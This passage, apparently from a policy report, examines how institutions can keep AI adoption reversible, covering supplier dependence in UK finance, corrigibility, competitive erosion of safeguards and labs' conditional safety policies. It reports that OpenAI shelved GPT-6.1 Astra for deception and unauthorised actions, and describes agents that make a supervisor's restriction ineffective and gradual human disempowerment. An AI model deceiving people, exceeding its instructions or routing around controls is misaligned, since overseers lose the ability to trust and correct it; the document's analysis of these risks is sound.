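The UK regime would be unlikely to catch a value error. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains that the Treasury chooses suppliers by how much a disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. A lending model that unfairly refuses one group of customers for six years causes no disruption in this sense. The Bank of England's 2027 resilience test would be unlikely to catch the error either. The Bank plans to include advanced AI, but the test concerns sophisticated cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's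 *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Still, a bank that has prepared properly for the loss of a supplier has done much of the work needed to leave one by choice.

### What UK supervisors found

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that different firms answered each time and that the survey's scope had changed, so the rise is only approximate.

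The growing dependence on outside suppliers is more striking. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, only about half said they monitored their systems continuously, and about half said they reviewed them periodically. A firm that does neither has a low q and would gain little from even an excellent exit plan.

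Firms were more cautious about handing over authority. In the full-survey group, 80% had AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to let agents take actions such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers within the next year. Many financial firms therefore already limit AI's role in actions that are hard to undo, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.

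None of these figures measures how difficult or expensive it would be for a firm to leave its AI suppliers. A firm that buys all its AI from one company might be able to leave in a month, while another with five suppliers might be unable to leave any of them. The next survey would be more useful if it asked firms how long it would take to replace each critical system and when they last tried.

Firms may also come to depend on versions of AI systems they did not choose. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, because one update can reach many banks at once. An update can also leave a bank with an exit plan written for a different system from the one it is running.

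### What a country would lose

Limits on individual firms may not limit a country's dependence. Every British bank could have two AI suppliers, all of them American. This risk became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for weeks. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quotes Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, warning that the UK's access could be "cut off at the whim of its partners". Having data centres on British soil would only partly help. The UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

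The Cabinet Office then asked the business department for an urgent assessment of what the UK would lose if its consumers and businesses were without frontier (the most advanced) AI models. The Financial Times reported the request, and Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) credits the newspaper in its summary of 19 August. The review was due to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published the request or an estimate, so the newspaper's report is the closest available source to a primary one.

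Such an estimate would be closer to an upper limit on k than to k itself. It would combine the cost of disruption with the benefits the country gives up, which belong in b. It would also assume a sudden loss of every frontier model, whereas a government that discovered a value error might be able to remove one model over a year. The estimate would be most useful if the government repeated it every year, which would give the first real figure for how fast dependence grows.

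Access could also end without government involvement. Some frontier AI companies rely on huge investment and may not be financially secure, according to a paper summarised in a University of Surrey press release.

### From evidence to a decision

An institution needs more than low exit costs to correct a mistake. It also needs institutional corrigibility, the ability to revise its own decisions when the evidence goes against them. Tran's review divides this ability into conditions that match the factors in the formula quite well. Someone must recognise and remember the evidence, which affects q. They must also pass it on to other institutions, be able to challenge the decision without being punished, and find a body with the authority to order a correction. These three steps make up r, so if each works 80% of the time, r is only about 51%. Finally, a workable alternative must still exist,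 which depends on k.

Tran calls the link between evidence and a body that can require a response "authoritative corrigibility". Organisations are most likely to leave out this link. A hospital may have a committee that reviews its AI systems every month but can only write to the department that bought them. In the table of limits, "retained legal authority" means that such a committee can stop the system and that the contract does not give the supplier a veto.

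Tran also compared the United States, China and France using OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators. These cover areas such as investment, skills and infrastructure, but hardly measure whether anyone can correct a decision or leave a system. A country could therefore score well on AI readiness while losing its ability to change course. The review is a conceptual synthesis of 72 references that Tran selected for relevance, so its conditions are reasonable but untested proposals.

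### When a restriction stops working

A limit can lose its effect while everyone still obeys it. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery business run by a group of AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out the vehicles. At first every trip needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then the checkers start saving routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries speed up and no agent breaks a rule. But the next time the supervisor withholds routes, the restriction is "operable but ineffective", because a checker has passed a stored route to a dispatcher over a repaired link and vehicles still enter the closed region.

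Han and Boyle define the problem precisely. An authorised intervention J is feasible if

risk(J) ≤ ε and service(J) ≥ u,

where risk(J) is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect after the agents have adapted, and service(J) is the amount of useful work that continues. The limits ε and u are set in advance. The system remains reversible as it grows if at least one intervention passes both tests at every step. Total shutdown meets any limit on risk but fails any minimum level of service, so it doesn't count. An office whose k has passed 3 is in much the same position, since it has a switch that it cannot sensibly use.

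Han and Boyle propose establishing a new means of control before the old one fails. In the delivery business, this could be a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region. The supervisor tests the gate while withholding routes is still an effective control, and only then lets the agents store routes. They also propose a written record for each restriction, listing what it blocks, the assumptions it relies on and which changes should prompt a new check.

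The benefits office could use the same method. If it switched off its AI, the debt team's software would still hold the old warnings about claimants and might act on them for years. The office could identify what it had to clean up by keeping a record of every place that receives the AI's output and checking again whenever somebody adds a connection. Han and Boyle also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, because stopping needs less evidence than starting again. They present these ideas as a research agenda and have not run experiments. They also leave open what to do when the agents belong to several organisations and no one controls them all.

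### Losing influence without a sudden failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers.

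Losses of human influence in one area also make it harder to correct losses in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits and most of its advice from AI systems has less ability to form an independent view, and less reason to listen when voters ask it to restrain companies that no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way even if no AI system seizes power and there is no single moment when things visibly go wrong.

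In the formula, r falls while k rises. Assuming certain detection, if r falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and k rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the value of the option to stop falls by 70%, from 0.405 to about 0.12. Either change alone would reduce it by half or less. Exit plans would not solve the problem, because they lower k but don't change r. The most important limits here are those that keep legal authority with people who are accountable to the public.

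The mechanism in this argument is real, but the conclusion depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role that gives them influence. Judging by the UK survey, financial firms have not gone nearly that far. Sienicki and Sienicki's reply, that delegation alone does not lead to disempowerment, is also somewhat persuasive. And laws can protect people's influence even when the economy no longer needs their work. Pensioners, for example, have a great deal of political power in many democracies although few of them work. But they vote alongside workers whom the economy still needs, so their example does not fully show what would happen if it needed nobody.

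### Depending safely on electricity and medicine

Modern societies would collapse without electricity, and critics of dependence limits can point out that nobody thinks this is a reason to keep a tenth of homes without it. By the measure used here, electricity is extremely hard to give up. People accept this because electricity has no aims that could turn out to be wrong, most of its failures are obvious at once, and a country can close a coal plant without giving up electric light. Even so, US hospitals have to test their emergency generators every month.

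Medicine is a closer comparison, because a drug can do harm that takes years to recognise. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Patients still depended on medicine, but not on Vioxx in particular, and their doctors could prescribe something else. It also helped that a long trial with a comparison group was under way.

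This is a good argument against capping the use of AI in general, and it suggests that an organisation should mainly avoid depending on any one system. The argument is weaker if the alternatives share the same faults, as competing language models often do, unlike many painkillers with different chemistry. If all of a benefits office's suppliers have the same bias, the office may have to return to its manual service, and a cap would have kept part of that service running.

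## Whether competition will erode the practices

Banks, private hospitals and AI companies can lose customers to rivals that skip these practices and so charge less or launch sooner. A public benefits office that has staff do some of its work without AI has no such rivals. Whether the practices last depends partly on how much a firm loses by keeping them when others don't.

### What a firm weighs up

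Let B be the harm that a practice avoids, and s the share of that harm that the firm would have borne itself, through lost customers, refunds or lawsuits. Let c be the practice's running cost, and m the profit the firm loses to rivals that do without it. A firm that cares only about profit keeps the practice if

sB > c + m.

With B = 6, c = 1 and m = 1, the firm gains only if s is above one third. Society gains at any value of s, because it avoids 6 of harm at a cost of 1, and the profit the firm loses goes to its rivals. The gain is smaller if customers who leave suffer the same harm at a rival. If a third of the harm moves with them, society avoids 4 instead of 6.

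Competition affects a firm's choice through m. If every rival has to keep the practice, none can win customers by dropping it, so m falls to zero and the firm prefers to keep the practice when s is above one sixth, instead of one third. A firm with s between one sixth and one third would welcome a rule that bound everyone, but would not keep the practice alone. A firm with s below one sixth would still rather avoid the practice, so the rule needs enforcement.

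That middle range may explain why AI executives ask for limits on their own industry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of the most capable models, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. We can't tell from the executives' statements which motive is stronger, since a firm that wanted protection from newcomers would make the same request.

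The share s also affects what a firm does once it has found an error. The formula for the option to stop includes the whole damage d, but a firm that bears only the share s of it gains sd − b − k by leaving. With b = 1 and d = 4, this gain is positive only if s is above a quarter when exit is free, or above a half when the exit cost is 1. Below the threshold, a profit-seeking firm would knowingly keep a harmful system, however good its monitoring.

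### Which practices are most exposed

Most of the five practices have one part that protects the firm and another that protects everyone else.

| Practice | What mainly protects the firm | What mainly protects others |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Short trials that catch crashes and complaints | Long-running hold-back groups |
| Sunset clause | A contract end date that lets the buyer renegotiate | An expiry that makes someone look for slow harm |
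| Non-AI fallback | Enough staff to cover an outage | Enough staff to replace a system with a value error |
| Portable data and spare suppliers | Almost all of it | Quicker correction of errors that affect the public |
| Limits on dependence | Not relying on one supplier | Caps on the share of decisions given to AI |

If the condition is correct, firms under competitive pressure are likely to give up the practices in the right-hand column first. A firm might keep a call centre large enough to cover an outage of a few hours, but close the part that could have run the service without AI for a year. Firms also have a financial reason to do this, since keeping part of the work manual costs far more than keeping a second supplier ready.

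Portability is the practice most likely to survive competition, but it protects buyers and works against suppliers' interests, so it will last only where buyers insist on it. Buyers don't always insist in time. The Pentagon, for example, turned to several suppliers only after its dispute with Anthropic.

A minister who has promised savings puts much the same pressure on a public body's manual service as a cheaper rival would put on a company's.

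### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The clearest written evidence of this pressure is in AI developers' own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

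It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These are real constraints, but they let the least careful competitor determine how far the standard can fall. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because criminals who already have one unguarded model gain little from a second. This reasoning applies better to misuse than to errors in a model's values, since a hospital using a biased model is not helped by the fact that another company's model is also biased.

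Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. The old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

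An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost that lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions. In both cases m is small. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, but Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

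Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

Both companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do, but neither document shows that a rival has yet caused either company to relax a safeguard in use. The documents also concern catastrophes, and cover little of what the five practices are for. OpenAI's framework tracks only risks that are measurable, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria, which excludes most errors that surface slowly. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, so s is fairly high for catastrophes.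 If developers hedge their promises even about these, they will probably promise less about harm spread thinly among strangers.

### Firms that cut staff, and firms that hired them back

Many firms have reduced the staff who could take over from an AI system. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts in the United States, counted about 55,000 in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, less than 5% of the year's total. The true figure could be lower, because some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because others replace departing staff with software without announcing it.

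Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so it had a reason to publicise the cut. These figures don't show whether the company could still do the work without AI, and finding out would require a rehearsal.

Some firms have resumed hiring people for work they had given to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

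In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The staff's union said calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, and let the staff keep their jobs.

These reversals are encouraging, but they fit the condition. Poor service annoyed the firms' own customers and showed up quickly in complaints and queues, so s was high and the detection lag was short. The patients whom the biased health score passed over were not the software company's customers, and most did not know the score existed. Nothing in either case suggests that a firm would have rehired people for the sake of those patients.

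### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a loss. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, shortly before the model's planned October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

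Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour that was closely related to that strength. After an April 2025 update made an earlier model flatter users, OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and it did so with Astra.

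Several things made the delay easier for OpenAI. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had something new to sell. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came amid an industry-wide push to slow down, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A release that went wrong that week would have hurt OpenAI more than usual. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions also harms the customers who pay for it, so OpenAI would have borne much of the damage.

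OpenAI also found the problem before release. The case shows that a developer can act on strong evidence of a fault found early, but not whether a developer would spend years looking for a fault that nobody has reported.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would cover its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary of a company post from late November, reports that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI argued in the post that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. It did not specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the checks.

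### Redundancy in aviation and banking

Airlines compete fiercely on price, but none can cut its fares by removing a pilot, because regulators in the United States and Europe require at least two on every large airliner. This expensive redundancy has lasted for decades, even though autopilots can fly most of a route. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as the current arrangement.

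Regulation of AI is unlikely to work as smoothly as regulation of aviation. A plane crash is obvious, investigators usually find the cause, and the airline loses passengers as well as an aircraft. A regulator that required a bank to have people make a tenth of its lending decisions would have no such obvious failure to cite in support of the rule.

Banks are a closer comparison, because their failures can build up unnoticed for years. Regulators make them fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A bank could usually earn its shareholders a higher return by using less of their money, but the rules prevent the whole industry from doing so. EU law also requires banks to have exit plans, so likewise no bank gains an advantage by skipping one.

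But countries compete too. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the UK's version of the latest international capital rules by a year, to January 2027, so it could see what the United States would do. The delay followed much the same logic as the AI developers' conditional promises.

### Two models of a race

Economists have recently tried to calculate how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The sooner a lab builds AI that is better than top human experts, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

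Suppose one more month of delay at a lab would cut the total hazard by V if every lab did the same. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and accepts the delay if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%.

This is the condition from the start of the section with s = 1/3. The 0.25% is c, the cost of receiving profits a month later, and the 2.5% is m, the lost chance of the prize, so V must be above 8.25%. If one rule binds all three labs, none of them falls behind the others and together they take the whole hazard into account, so V needs to be above only 0.25%.

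In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the one the common rule achieves.

These figures follow from assuming a strong race and don't measure how strong the race is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4%, but the gap is much smaller.

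Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, partly because their firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Two firms develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster can happen only when the leading model is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

For example, suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety advances at 60% of racing speed. Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, then lowers their profit growth by 4 percentage points a year. Both firms do better pacing together than racing together if the effective risk of disaster from racing, which averages over how the danger grows, is above 4% a year. Even then, either firm might gain by pulling ahead, so restraint is not guaranteed. In the model, the firms race when the risk is low, either racing or pacing can persist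 when it is intermediate, and only pacing can persist when it is high.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide unreleased models, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Public information about what labs are running internally would therefore help even without a limit on speed.

Both models are about the development of new AI, not its use in hospitals or banks, and about disasters that would destroy the firms themselves. An error that leaves a million people slightly worse off does not threaten the supplier's survival, so it resembles the low-risk case, in which self-interest does not restrain firms.

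### Making firms bear more of the harm

Liability raises s. If a firm had to pay promptly for all the harm it caused, it would keep every practice whose benefit exceeded c + m. This incentive is weaker when errors surface slowly. Suppose victims have an even chance of winning full compensation, and the firm pays six years after it causes the harm. At a discount rate of 10%, the payment counts for 56% of its amount, so s is about 0.28. That is below the one third needed in the example, and s would be lower still if some victims never learned that software was involved.

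The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes some claims easier to prove. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not compensate someone refused a loan by a biased program. Most claims expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A patient who missed out on extra nursing because of a health score would still have to show that the nursing would have prevented the illness.

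Insurance can turn a distant liability into a premium that the firm pays this year. An insurer could also charge less to firms that run hold-back groups or rehearse their exit plans. But insurers base prices largely on past claims, and an error that nobody has noticed hasn't led to any. Asbestos claims arrived decades after insurers sold the policies, and helped bring the Lloyd's of London market close to ruin in the early 1990s. A faulty model used by thousands of firms could lead to a similar surge in claims. Some insurers may refuse the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

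### Binding every rival

A large buyer can reduce m to zero within its own market by setting the same terms for every bidder. If a national health service required five years of outcome data from every supplier of risk scores, no bidder could undercut the others by leaving it out. These terms would not apply to private hospitals, though, and a small town spends too little to insist on them. They also last only as long as the buyer cares about them, and a ministry that bears little of the harm may drop them when its budget shrinks.

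Sector rules apply to firms that no single buyer could influence. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes, and that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. A cap that suits benefit decisions could be pointless for warehouse scheduling. But sector rules require regulators who understand each sector, and firms can lobby each regulator separately. As in banking, a regulator may also hold back for fear of driving business abroad.

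For the most capable models, governments could limit the speed of development, perhaps through the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Governments have so far acted less systematically. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. This was a staged rollout imposed from outside, but a request to one company does not stop its rivals from taking its customers.

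The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, covers more firms but does not limit speed. The signatories agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, with no penalties for falling short. Gan's racing model predicts that the accord will not slow the race. In the model, if the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

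An agreement to slow down could also break competition law, since competitors who jointly restrict what they produce may be running a cartel. Gan supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, and notes that US guidance calls for case-by-case review of qualifying joint ventures and standards. The model does not show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

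A government may want to limit the risk from AI without giving a foreign rival time to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In the paper's example, development may take up to 30 months. Making the final model safe enough would take at least 17 months of safety research, even if the lab put all its computing power into it. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the same work would take at least 34 months, so no rule could keep both promises.

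At 69% of the assumed productivity, one policy does keep both. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops at the usual pace with its increased computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for the 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator could not yet know which case applied. The model also assumes that the lab obeys and that the rival does not respond.

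An international agreement would deal with that rival directly, but governments feel competitive pressure at least as strongly as firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Each side would also need to verify the other's compliance, which is difficult when a lab can keep its best model secret. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. Governments might also restrict trade in advanced chips, though chips have many harmless uses and can be smuggled.

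Most of the five practices do not need an international treaty. A French benefits office does not compete with a Japanese one, and few patients would go abroad to use a hospital with fewer staff in reserve. A national rule can remove most of the competitive pressure on hospitals, schools, courts and local banks. Only companies that develop general-purpose models and firms that sell services worldwide need international rules.

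### How competition helps

Competition also keeps alternatives available. A hospital cannot replace its supplier if no other supplier exists, and a monopolist has little reason to make its customers' data easy to move. A newcomer gains from building tools that import a customer's records. The Pentagon could replace Claude partly because other developers already had models to offer. If customers can leave easily, a supplier bears more of the harm that customers notice, which raises s.

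The first few rivals provide most of this benefit. Suppose each rival's system has a 50% chance of sharing a given fault, independently of the others. With one rival, a customer has a 50% chance of finding a system without the fault. A second rival raises this to 75%, and a third to about 88%. Competing language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gains from extra rivals are probably smaller.

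Extra labs can also make the race worse. In Gan's racing model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The model assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. If every lab published its findings immediately, the race would disappear, because no lab could get ahead. But in practice labs release findings late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

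Competition can also preserve human service if customers will pay for it. A bank whose staff answer the phone can advertise that, and Klarna's change of policy suggests that some customers care. This protects work that customers can see. A loan applicant will notice if nobody answers the phone, but cannot tell whether the bank still employs people who could judge the application without software.

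A rule that binds every supplier can make AI adoption harder to reverse if complying costs small firms as much as large ones. A duty to run long comparisons of large groups, for example, could bankrupt a new supplier that has few users to spread the cost over. If small suppliers close, customers who find an error have fewer alternatives to switch to. A regulator could avoid this by running the comparisons itself and charging suppliers in proportion to their revenue.
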